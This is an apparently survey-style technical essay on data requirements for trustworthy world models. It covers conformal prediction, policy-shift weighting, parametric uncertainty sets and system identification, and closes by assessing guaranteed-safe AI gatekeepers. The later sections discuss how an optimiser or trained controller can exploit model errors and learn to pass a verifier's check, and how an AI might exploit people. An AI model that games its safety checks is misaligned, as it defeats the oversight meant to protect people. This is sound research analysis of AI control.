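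A conformal set contains the outcome, whereas a credal set contains the distribution over outcomes. If a pump will be healthy, worn or broken with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a 95% prediction set has to include all three states even if the model is perfect. More data would shrink a credal set towards the true probabilities but leave the prediction set unchanged. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to choose the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball around the predicted latent dynamics, which is closer to a credal set.

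### Coverage is an average over situations

If a robot handles glass in one run out of a thousand, a set with 99.9% coverage may be wrong in every run with glass. Someone verifying the robot would prefer a coverage guarantee that holds at each input separately. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without further assumptions, only sets with infinite expected length can have this guarantee.

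To see why, suppose the true distribution is changed in a tiny neighbourhood of an input x so that the outcome there is always y, where y can be any outcome. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the n samples almost certainly miss it, so the data stay the same. A method whose guarantee holds for every distribution must also cover the changed one, so its set at x must contain y with probability of about 1 − α. This is true for every y, so if the outcomes lie in a bounded region, the set must on average fill about a fraction 1 − α of that region. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats this bounded case separately.

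*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the result holds for every distribution in which no single input has positive probability, so the sets are wide even on well-behaved systems. The result does not apply to finite tables, because each state that can occur has positive probability and eventually appears in the data. Assuming a Lipschitz condition also avoids it, but accurate predictions everywhere then take ε^−(d+2) samples again.

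A compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups, such as runs with glass and runs without. Each group needs its own 999 runs, so ten groups need 9,990. If the groups were cells of side 0.1 in ten dimensions, there would be 10^10 of them, and calibration would take about 10^13 runs. Coverage within each group still holds if some groups become more common, but *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that ordinary calibration gives too little coverage when harder groups become more frequent.

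A valid set can also be too wide to be useful. Calibration takes 999 runs whether the model is good or bad, but a bad model gets a larger q. On the racing car, Mao and colleagues bound the error of a forecast safety probability by 0.09 on average, which turns a forecast of 95% into a range from 86% to 100%. You can't certify a requirement of 99% by recalibrating such a model, so the model itself has to improve.

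### Score the whole run

Coverage of 99.9% at each step gives no guarantee for a run of 1,000 steps, because the union bound on the probability of a miss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If misses were independent, only 37% of runs would have none. By this bound, guaranteeing 99.9% coverage for the whole run requires a miss rate of one in a million at each step, which takes 999,999 calibration transitions.

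Scoring each run by its worst step requires 999 runs, or 999,000 transitions. This saves almost no data, but the proof then assumes only that the runs are exchangeable. Treating individual transitions as exchangeable is hard to justify, because consecutive transitions within a run depend on each other. Seo and colleagues also score whole runs, but they ignore a chosen fraction of each run's steps, those with the highest uncertainty. If that fraction were 5%, a run of 1,000 steps could exceed the threshold 50 times and still count as covered.

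### A new policy changes the errors

A planner that uses a world model looks for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models*. The calibration runs came from another policy, so they may contain few of these actions. The planner's runs are then not exchangeable with the calibration runs, even though neither the system nor the model has changed.

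If the analyst knows how the new policy differs, weights can correct for it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, give the weight of a calibration transition from state s with action a as

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where d is how often each policy visits the state and π is how often it picks the action there. The threshold q becomes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. With exact weights, the coverage under the new policy is again at least 1 − α. With estimated weights, it falls by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one that the weights imply. The weights can come from a classifier that learns to tell old state-action pairs from new ones, which doesn't require any outcomes under the new policy.

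They tested this on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, using 192 transitions of a real robot arm. They simulated a new policy by making transitions with large movements more common, and the model's errors are larger for those. Each calibration set was 500 random draws from the 192 transitions. At a target of 90%, the results were:

| Total variation distance between old and new | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size |
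|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raised it from 73 to 125 in the last row, but coverage fell to 83.8%.

The test favoured the method because the weights depended only on the size of the movement, and the classifier had the right formula for them. A real change of policy affects the whole latent space, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says the main obstacle to using these methods in practice is that ratios like these weights are hard to evaluate in high dimensions. Mittal and Gupta also derive a coverage bound from the classifier's error, but in the last row it guarantees only 66.5%. The sets cover one step at a time, and the experiment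 did not check whether they were narrow enough to exclude unsafe states.

The weights are far more uneven for whole runs, because the action ratios multiply from step to step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step divides the effective sample size by 1.04. After 50 steps, 999 runs have an effective sample size of about 141, far fewer than a 99.9% set requires. After 1,000 steps, the divisor is about 10^17. As with any log, weighting cannot help if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

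### Other ways to handle a new policy

Adaptive methods widen the set after a miss and narrow it after a success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near the target even when the shift is unknown. They react only after the model has been wrong, so they suit frequent small errors better than a single catastrophic one.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, estimate the lost coverage from unlabelled data by measuring how far probability has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. This transport distance cannot replace the weights. Mittal and Gupta construct a density that alternates between slightly high and slightly low on thin strips. As the strips get thinner, its transport distance from the uniform distribution shrinks to zero, while the total variation distance stays the same. But if the scores vary smoothly, such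 fine differences hardly affect coverage, and a small transport distance limits the loss.

The analyst can also calibrate for a list of m policies by drawing one at random for each calibration run. If the set's miss rate on this mixture is at most α/m, no single policy can have a miss rate above α, because the mixture's miss rate is the average over the m policies. For ten policies and 99.9% coverage for each, this takes 9,999 runs. The guarantee does not cover policies outside the list.

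Calibrating again with runs of the final policy is simpler, but if the planner uses the set, a new q changes the planner's choices and therefore the distribution of errors. The set may then require another calibration. The analyst can avoid repeating this indefinitely by freezing the planner and its set and testing them together on fresh runs.

### Tests on image-based models

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal sets inside a planner. Their model predicts the next latent state s⁺ from camera images, and a second network predicts a matrix Σ that describes the likely shape of the error e. The score is

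$$e^\top \Sigma(s,a)^{-1} e,$$

so each set is an ellipsoid that can differ from state to state. For a run of T steps with a total miss rate of δ, they use a rate of δ/T at each step. With δ = 0.05 and T = 50, this requires at least 999 calibration transitions. The planner then keeps every state that these errors could lead to inside the predicted safe region, and close to the calibration data.

They tested the planner on 35 random starts and goals per task. When a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting it too high, 94% of runs were safe, compared with 31% for a similar planner without the error sets. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the figures were 100% and 69%. On a third task, both planners were always safe. The sets clearly helped on the first two tasks, but 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. The proof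 assumes that errors under the planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which came from randomised runs.

Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold at which their filter treats a prediction as unreliable. In a simulated task where a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate over 1,000 random starts was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored the ensemble's disagreement and 20% with the calibrated one. The calibration data contained only familiar situations, so the calibration guarantee limits false alarms in those situations but not how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses.

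Mao and colleagues had much more data. They set aside 60,000 samples for the conformal step on the racing car and 90,000 on the balancing pole. Their bounds were meant to contain the calibration error 95% of the time, and did so 96.2% of the time for the car, 96.1% for the pole and 98.5% for a small physical car. The bounds apply to average forecasts over groups of samples, so they don't cover the forecast for a single image.

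In the same study, a shift in the images made a safety check much less reliable. The safety network classified 0.4% of unsafe images as safe when it was given ordinary images of the racing car, but 53% when it was given distorted images produced by the world model's own predictions. Adjusting the network to each image as it arrived, without any new labels, reduced this to 7%.

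## Choose between a scientific model with few parameters and a generic one

A generic model of smooth dynamics needs so much data because each observation gives information only about nearby states. But if the equation is known except for a few parameters, every observation helps to estimate those parameters, whichever state it comes from, and the estimates also apply to states that nobody has sampled.

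If the twenty machines in the ring are identical, the model has only eight unknown probabilities instead of the factored model's 160, and the analyst can pool observations from all the machines, which is called parameter tying. With ideal coverage, achieving a joint L1 error of 0.1 then requires 236,000 transitions instead of 6.6 million.

An equation can also connect probabilities that differ. Suppose a running machine fails with probability f(k) = θ₁ + θ₂k when k of its neighbours are down. If the data put f(0) between 0.04 and 0.06 and f(1) between 0.14 and 0.16, then

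$$f(2)=2f(1)-f(0)$$

lies between 0.22 and 0.28, even if nobody has ever seen a machine with both neighbours down. This range is three times as wide as the other two because their errors add up, but a table without the equation would allow anything from 0 to 1.

### Turn intervals into limits on parameters

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, illustrates the general method with a Mars rover that has to collect samples and return home. The controller communicates with the rover over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the coefficients v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

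The analyst first computes a confidence interval from l to u for each transition probability, as for any interval MDP. Each interval then limits the parameters:

$$l \le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u.$$

On a plot with θ₁ and θ₂ as axes, each interval gives a strip between two parallel lines, and the parameter values that fit all the data lie where the strips overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct, and the overlap then contains the true values. Going from intervals to parameters therefore doesn't increase the failure probability beyond δ.

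For example, suppose the probability is between 0.70 and 0.80 at a position with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, and between 0.50 and 0.60 at one with coefficients 0.1 and 0.9. At a position where both coefficients are 0.5, the probability is the average of the other two probabilities, so it must lie between 0.60 and 0.70 even if the rover has never been there.

The same parameters govern the whole model, so this set is not rectangular and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set in one of three ways:

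- Each state-action pair may use its own parameter values from the overlap. This is the tightest option, but the verifier has to solve a linear program for every pair at every step of value iteration.
- Each distinct formula gets an interval from its lowest to its highest value over the overlap. This takes two linear programs per formula and produces an ordinary interval MDP.
- Each parameter gets its own interval. This takes only two linear programs per parameter, but it ignores how the parameters limit each other, so the result can be looser than the original intervals.

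### Results for up to 1.7 million states

The experiments tested the method on six kinds of problem. For each kind, they used 100,000 sampled runs with random actions to bound the value of the policy that is best in the true model, with 99.9% confidence. The table compares the parametric set with separate intervals, one per formula, which already benefit from parameter tying.

| Problem | States | Parameters | Separate intervals | Parametric set |
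|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, success probability | 191,868 | 6 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Rover, success probability | 550,447 | 6 | 0 to 0.895 | 0.619 to 0.647 |
| Rover, success probability | 1,749,083 | 6 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Aircraft, success probability | 294,458 | 6 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game, expected money | 93,825 | 2 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
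| Customer engagement, expected cost | 19,994 | 5 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

On the rover problems, the separate intervals cannot rule out that failure is certain. The parametric bounds are at most 0.036 wide, and they widen only slightly as the number of states grows ninefold, because there are still six parameters to learn.

The gain is smallest for customer engagement, where the model has 59,962 transitions but only 61 distinct formulas, so parameter tying already pools most of the data. One published result for another problem, an underwater glider, must contain an error. With 2,397 states, the expected travel time is at least 62.3 under the separate intervals and at most 59.1 under the parametric set. The parametric set is part of the set defined by the separate intervals, so these two ranges should overlap.

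The extra computation is often small. The largest rover problem took 38 minutes, compared with 36 for separate intervals, but the tightest method exceeded the two-hour limit on all three rover problems. On the aircraft problem, the tightest method took 74 minutes instead of 15 and narrowed the bounds to 0.769 and 0.838. Computing one interval per formula timed out on a double betting game with 185,209 formulas. Computing one interval per parameter worked there, but on a small engagement problem it gave an upper bound of 5,422 on a cost for which every other method, including separate intervals, gave an upper bound below 50.

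These results assume that the parameters stay the same from run to run. If they depend on the weather, a million runs on one day are little help in estimating the next day's parameters. For this case, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* samples many environments, bounds the policy's performance in each from its own runs, and then bounds the risk that a new environment gives a worse result. Even if the performance in each environment were known exactly, it would take 459 environments to show with 99% confidence that this risk is below 1%.

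### How fast the parameters become known

For systems with continuous states, control engineers call this task system identification. In a linear system, the next state is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where u is the control input, w is random noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. Least squares estimates them from a single run of T steps with an error of order √((n + m)/T), for n state variables and m inputs.

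Set membership estimation builds an uncertainty set directly, by discarding every pair of matrices that would require noise above an assumed bound at any step. If the bound is correct, the remaining set contains the true system, even if the noise isn't random. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved the first finite-sample rate for this method on dynamical systems in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*. For common noise distributions, the diameter of the set shrinks as n^1.5(n + m)²/T, up to logarithmic factors.

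A simple case shows why the rate is 1/T instead of 1/√T. Suppose a sensor reads a constant plus uniform noise between −1 and 1. Each reading rules out all values more than 1 away from it, so the highest and lowest readings determine the set of values that remain. After 1,000 readings, this set has an average width of 0.004, while a 99% confidence interval around the mean is 0.094 wide. But if the analyst assumes a noise bound of 1.1, the width never falls below 0.2, and if the assumed bound is 0.9, one reading in ten rules out the true value.

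Li and colleagues also give a version that learns the noise bound from data, but its proven rate is slower by a factor of √n. The dependence on dimension is a bigger drawback. For ten state variables and two inputs, the proven rate for set membership beats the one for least squares only after about 1.7 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends both rates to nonlinear systems in which the unknown parameters multiply known functions of the state and input. Examples include a pendulum of unknown length and mass and a drone of unknown mass and inertia. The known functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Such a function cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so small random changes to the inputs eventually reveal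 every parameter. The system must also stay within bounds. The theorem proves that suitable constants exist but gives no general formula for them, so it cannot be used to calculate in advance how much data is needed.

If the analyst doesn't know the functions, the rate depends on how many candidate functions there are. According to *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026), researchers have proved rates close to 1/√T for systems that switch between several linear laws. For general nonlinear classes, the guarantees depend on metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. If the functions are known only to be smooth, metric entropy grows exponentially with the dimension.

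### Linear systems that are hard to learn

Few parameters don't guarantee a small data budget, even for linear systems. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that for some classes of systems with n state variables, every method needs at least

$$\frac{4^{n-3}}{3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples in the worst case to estimate A to within ε. With n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 2.6 × 10^12.

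The paper's example is a chain in which each variable weakly influences the next. Noise enters at the first variable and fades along the chain, so the second-to-last variable barely varies and its effect on the last one is almost undetectable. If the signal's amplitude halves at each link, its variance falls by a factor of four, so each additional link quadruples the data needed. If the links can be arbitrarily weak, no finite number of samples is enough.

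The amount of data needed grows polynomially with n if noise or inputs reach every variable directly. Otherwise, it depends on how many steps a disturbance takes to reach all the variables. In simulations, adding an input at every second variable changed the growth from apparently exponential to polynomial. Much larger inputs at the end of the chain would also work, if the equipment can tolerate them.

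An analyst might reasonably ignore a coefficient that has no visible effect, unless a new controller drives the quiet variable directly. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that a learner's regret can grow exponentially with the dimension, so the problem affects control as well as parameter estimates. Hidden states add another difficulty, and *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) describes learning a partially observed and possibly unstable linear system from a single run as a significant open challenge.

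### Parameters that the planned data cannot separate

Some experiments never reveal a parameter, however long they last. In the pendulum, the angular velocity changes at each step by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{g}{l}\sin\alpha+\frac{1}{Ml^2}\,u,$$

where α is the angle, l the length, M the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the torque. If the controller always applies the torque u = −c sin α, the data determine only the sum g/l + c/(Ml²). Infinitely many pairs of length and mass fit equally well, and they predict different motions under another controller. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, warns of this problem more generally. A model trained only on records of a system under one controller learns correlations that the controller created, so it will usually mispredict other actions. Adding random torque separates the two parameters.

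Random inputs can also be too small to reveal a coefficient's effect. In an example from Musavi and colleagues, an unknown coefficient has an effect only when the state exceeds 4. With the planned inputs and noise, the state never exceeds 3, so the uncertainty about this coefficient never shrinks. A beam that buckles only above a certain load would behave similarly. To learn the coefficient, the analyst has to push the system into a region that may be dangerous.

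For a model like the rover's, the analyst can check before collecting any data whether the overlap of the strips will stay long in one direction. This happens if v₁ and v₂ are in the same proportion at every position on the planned route, because all the strips are then parallel. The data then give tight predictions only at positions with that same proportion.

### A wrong equation can give a narrow set

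Suppose the failure formula for the ring is wrong when both neighbours are down. A machine still fails with probability 0.05 when no neighbour is down and 0.15 when one is. With both down, it is overloaded and fails with probability 0.45, but the formula predicts 0.25. If the log never includes a case with both neighbours down, more data will only narrow the set around 0.25.

If the log does include such cases, the parametric set can be empty, meaning that no parameter values fit all the intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues use this as a test of the equation. A correct equation gives an empty set with probability at most δ, so an empty set is strong evidence that the equation is wrong.

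The parametric set can be most misleading just before it becomes empty. Suppose the observed frequencies match the true probabilities and the analyst uses Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.01. After 1,250 observations of each case, the set puts the failure probability between 0.399 and 0.401 when both neighbours are down, but the true value is 0.45. After 1,280 observations, the set is empty. A set much narrower than the amount of data justifies is therefore a warning sign.

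A more sensitive test is to check directly whether f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) is zero, as the formula implies. With about 480 observations of each case and a 1% false-alarm rate, this test has a 99% chance of detecting that the value is not zero. Either test needs a hundred times as much data to detect an error one tenth as large.

Neither test can detect an error in cases the data do not cover, or one that other parameter values can offset. Parameter tying can also hide errors. If half the machines fail with probability 0.05 and half with probability 0.15, pooling their data gives an estimate of 0.10 and reveals no contradiction. When the set is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the original intervals. That is safe only if the analyst recomputes them without tying, because the pooled intervals also depend on the equation.

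### Allow for an error in the equation

A discrepancy term lets the true probability differ from the formula by up to ζ in each case. If ζ is large enough, the set contains the true system again, but observing one case now reveals less about the others. In the ring example, ζ has to be at least 0.05. Even with unlimited data on machines with at most one neighbour down, the failure probability with both neighbours down could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. Learning it to within 0.01 takes about 32,000 observations of that case, as many as without an equation.

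The data can show that ζ is too small, but only engineering knowledge can show that it is large enough where there are no observations.

A hybrid model learns the discrepancy between the scientific equation and the true dynamics as a function of the state. This saves data if the discrepancy varies more slowly than the full dynamics. For a smooth function of ten variables and an error of 0.05, the rate ε^−(d+2) gives 4.1 × 10^15 samples. If the discrepancy varies only a tenth as fast, the cells can be ten times as wide in each direction, and the total falls to about 410,000, ignoring constants. But halving the error still multiplies the data by about 4,000, and the analyst has to justify the assumption about how fast the discrepancy varies.

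### Reduced-order models and programs

Sometimes engineers know the equations but can't solve them fast enough for control. A reduced-order model describes the system with a few dominant patterns and calculates how their strengths change. Ghosh describes one for the air temperature in a data centre. Its developers built the model from about a hundred measurement points and tested it in a working control loop. The model came with a bound on its prediction error, calculated before the controller used the prediction.

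Such bounds have limits too. Ghosh notes that their constants needed calibration at each site and that they covered only seconds ahead. In some models of turbulent flow, the patterns changed when the controller acted. A bound derived from the full equations covers only the error from simplifying them, so the analyst still has to allow for errors in the equations themselves.

If the rules of a system are completely known, a program can serve as its world model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the program from a description of the rules. They accept the program if it runs without violating stated invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. On three small test systems, the programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. They were also correct on every question about situations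 far outside the usual range, while a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions was correct on none.

The programs need no training data because the rules already contain the necessary information. But "verified" here means only that a program passed the checks. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, although none was correct in every branch. The rules may also be wrong for the real system, and testing them takes as many error-free samples as testing a decoder does.

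### When a generic model is better

A generic model is the better choice when nobody can write down a useful equation, as with raw camera images or the movements of a crowd. Schwoebel and colleagues also leave systems that work directly with pixels to learned models.

Given enough samples, a generic model can become more accurate than an existing equation, because its error keeps falling while the equation's bias remains. At the convergence rate for smooth functions, the generic model overtakes an equation with a bias of 0.05 after about 160,000 samples in two dimensions and 4.1 × 10^15 in ten. The samples also have to cover the states that matter. In power grids and chemical plants, as Ghosh points out, the most informative states are faults and overloads, which a careful operator refuses to sample.

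## Judge whether the guarantees reach the world models of guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to let an AI system act only after a proof that its chance of causing serious harm is acceptably low. Zac Hatfield-Dodds summarises the design from the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the model covers the real world.

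### What the world model has to do

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme to build tools for such proofs. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that checks a controller against a world model before the controller may run. A specification might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The limit has to hold for an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and the model has to include every causal pathway by which the deployment may cause harm.

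A world model in guaranteed-safe AI can have continuous states. It can also combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, where the analyst knows what is possible but not how likely it is, as in a credal set. AI systems would help write the models from scientific papers, design drawings and measurements, and teams of people would audit the models.

The plan avoids some of the data problem by limiting its guarantees to a finite horizon and choosing its applications carefully. The main difficulty in a suitable field should be the number of interacting parts. Dalrymple excludes fields that lack a scientific consensus, are hard to measure or are too sensitive to initial conditions. Success at balancing an electricity grid, one of the suggested applications, would not show whether the method works where observations are scarce.

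### The programme in late 2026

ARIA has since cancelled much of the work that would have tested world models of physical systems. It stopped a planned effort to train specialised AI systems because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models would probably soon gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped its second funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access, but AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Neither reason concerns data, so the cancellations remove a test of the method but are not evidence that it fails.

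The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA was still inviting applications in early December 2026, according to the site menu on its *Opportunity seeds* page.

Cybersecurity needs far less data than physical control because the verifier can read a program's transition rules from its code instead of estimating them. The verifier still has to assume that the hardware works and that attackers can do only what the model allows. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall. It would show that AI can reduce the work of producing proofs, but not that anyone can learn an adequate world model from observations.

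The funded work has produced some models of physical operations. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical work on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the work on factored and parametric uncertainty sets, leads an active project on certifying AI agents.

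Sceptics doubt that the method can work for most physical and social systems. They argue that the model must cover every route to harm, and that its uncertainty set must contain the truth yet be tight enough that something useful can still be approved. They also say that a strong optimiser will exploit the model's errors and that nobody can sample the worst events.

### Routes to harm outside the model

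A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is certain to include every way an AI system might exploit people. This objection is strong for a system that talks freely with the public, because the relevant states include people's beliefs, which a log of conversations doesn't record.

For a narrower system, the analyst can leave some events out of the model if their frequency is bounded. Suppose a controller may fail with probability at most 0.01 over 50 steps, and the modelled risk is at most 0.001. That leaves 0.009 for events outside the model. If every such event counts as a failure, they may occur with probability up to 0.00018 per step. If their rate is constant, about 25,600 steps without one would show with 99% confidence that it is within this limit.

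This approach does not work for catastrophes. If the total risk over 50 steps must be below one in a million, the analyst needs at least 230 million steps without an unmodelled event. At one step per hour, that takes 26,000 years. Someone also has to recognise such events when they happen, and the new controller must not make them more common.

### A set that contains the real system

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The objection is correct, and a tiny δ doesn't answer it, because δ bounds only the probability of an unlucky sample. If the engineers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that their equations omit an important mechanism, the proof alone can't support a claim that the overall risk is lower than that.

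Moving the problem can still make it easier, because reviewers can check an explicit assumption. For instance, they can inspect the wiring to see whether two pumps have separate power supplies. Physical laws are the most useful assumptions because they also apply to states that nobody has visited. Conservation of energy limits how fast a robot arm can move after any fault. But brake wear and the operator's actions can't be derived from it, so the analyst has to bound those with data or allow for the worst case.

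The requirement is also weaker than some critics suppose, because the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Martinez Suñe makes this point in reply to Andrew Dickson, who takes advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively 0%. Allowing some risk makes the goal more realistic, but a probability bound still fails if the uncertainty set excludes the true system.

The guarantee depends on the model being right, so it makes sense to monitor the system while it runs for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes the plan to do this, but calls it pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee. When the verifier can no longer approve the main controller, Dalrymple plans to switch to a backup that is safe in a wider range of situations. This helps if the mismatch appears before the harm, as when a bearing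 overheats for hours, but not if a relay fails without warning the first time it is needed.

### A bound tight enough to approve something

The same commenter overgeneralizes in calling it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both certain to include the truth and precise enough to be useful. The parametric bounds for the Mars rover were narrow enough to be useful, provided the equations were right. But the error bounds for the neural abstractions of simple control tasks, which had far less structure to rely on, did not rule anything out.

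In an online discussion, a critic of Dalrymple's plan objected that the state space would be too large. Some verification tools first build a Markov chain by computing the neural controller's action in each state. With a realistic world model, such a tool would run out of time and miss some states, or would have to merge states and lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that verifiers need to merge states and that existing methods will probably not scale well, but expected AI systems to learn good ways of merging them. Dalrymple argued that the resulting bounds can be valid even for a model with infinitely many states, though they may be too loose to justify approving the controller.

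Both were discussing how much computation a bound takes once there is a world model. If the equations are known, the verifier can calculate how much the transition probabilities vary within each group of merged states, without any samples. Suppose these probabilities differ by at most the distance between states, in a space with sides of length 1. To keep the total error over 50 steps below 0.01, each group can be only 0.0002 wide. That makes 5,000 groups in one dimension, 25 million in two and 1.25 × 10^11 in three. Learned groupings could be much coarser where precision doesn't matter. But if the model is learned from data, no way of merging states can remove its statistical error.

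Defenders can point out that a gatekeeper needs only an upper limit on one kind of harm, not an accurate model of everything. Using a one-sided bound alone reduces the data needed only slightly. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure probability is at most 0.01 above its estimate takes 23,026 runs, compared with 26,492 for a two-sided bound. Treating every poorly understood state as a failure reduces the data needed by more, and it hardly raises the bound if the controller rarely reaches those states.

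If the bound is too loose, the gatekeeper refuses the controller, which is much better than approving a dangerous one. But refusal is safe only if the system has a safe backup. An aircraft in flight can't switch off its controls, so its backup needs its own certificate. Frequent refusals also encourage people to use systems without a gatekeeper. Dalrymple accepted that safety doesn't matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones, and hoped that guaranteed systems would provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

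If an uncertainty set is narrow but excludes the true dynamics, a dangerous controller can pass verification. The argument that failure only leads to safe controllers being refused therefore doesn't apply to such a set.

### Optimisation against the model

A model can be accurate on average and still mislead an optimiser. Suppose it is completely wrong about one state-action pair, which makes up one in 10,000 logged transitions, and exact everywhere else. A controller that behaves like the logging policy encounters this pair in about 0.5% of 50-step runs. If the model wrongly predicts a large reward there, an optimiser may steer towards the pair in every run, so about 200 times as many runs would encounter the error.

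Dalrymple's plan includes a similar search during training. The verifier can remove actions it would reject, and cases where a controller fails the check can become new training examples, so the controller learns to pass the check. This is harmless if the uncertainty set contains the true system and the bound covers every policy, because the bound then holds for whichever controller training finds. But if the model omits a hazard, the verifier cannot produce an example of it, and the controller may choose the dangerous route because it is shorter, without intent to deceive.

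The sceptics are therefore right that average accuracy isn't enough for a guarantee. Conformal sets calibrated on data from another policy aren't enough either. An uncertainty set for the whole model is enough, but it needs far more data unless a justified scientific model keeps the number of unknowns small.

### Events that nobody can sample

Engineers can sometimes certify that a disaster is rare by testing the system's parts. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and engineers want to show that each fails less than 1% of the time. About 570 trials of each safeguard without a failure would show this for all three with 99% confidence. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of a disaster is then below one in a million. This takes about 1,700 trials in total, while showing the same thing by testing the whole system would take 4.6 million runs without a failure.

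The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If a shared cause disables all three once in 100,000 uses, a disaster is at least ten times as likely as the certificate allows. The 1,700 trials would have less than a 2% chance of including that cause. Engineers have to look for shared causes in the design, or test the safeguards together under conditions that could disable all of them.

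This method works for machines with known parts and separate test rigs. It is much harder to apply to a financial system or a society, where nobody can list all the parts, test them separately or restart after a failure. The sceptical argument is therefore weakest for narrow engineered systems and strongest for AI systems that act across the whole economy. For example, a small model of one substation is not a model of the national grid, even though both obey the same physics.

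### What capable AI makes cheaper

AI systems can already do much of the laborious work in formal verification. They can write models and search for proofs, which a small trusted program then checks. They may also find better ways to merge states. Ammann expects this to make trust depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A proof checker that rejects false proofs still can't detect a hazard missing from the model.

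The lower bounds apply to every learner, so more capable AI still needs the same minimum number of observations for a given class of models. Two pump models that produce identical readings stay indistinguishable until someone opens a pump or adds a sensor. AI can still reduce the need for new data by finding old measurements, choosing informative experiments or suggesting a smaller class of models. For the ring of twenty machines, an AI system could suggest the factored model within seconds, but someone would still need evidence that the machines fail independently.

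### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In one branch of learning theory, researchers try to avoid modelling everything. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary may choose any distribution in the set and can change it from round to round. The hypothesis therefore describes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest open. Appel and Kosoy later renamed these problems robust bandits.

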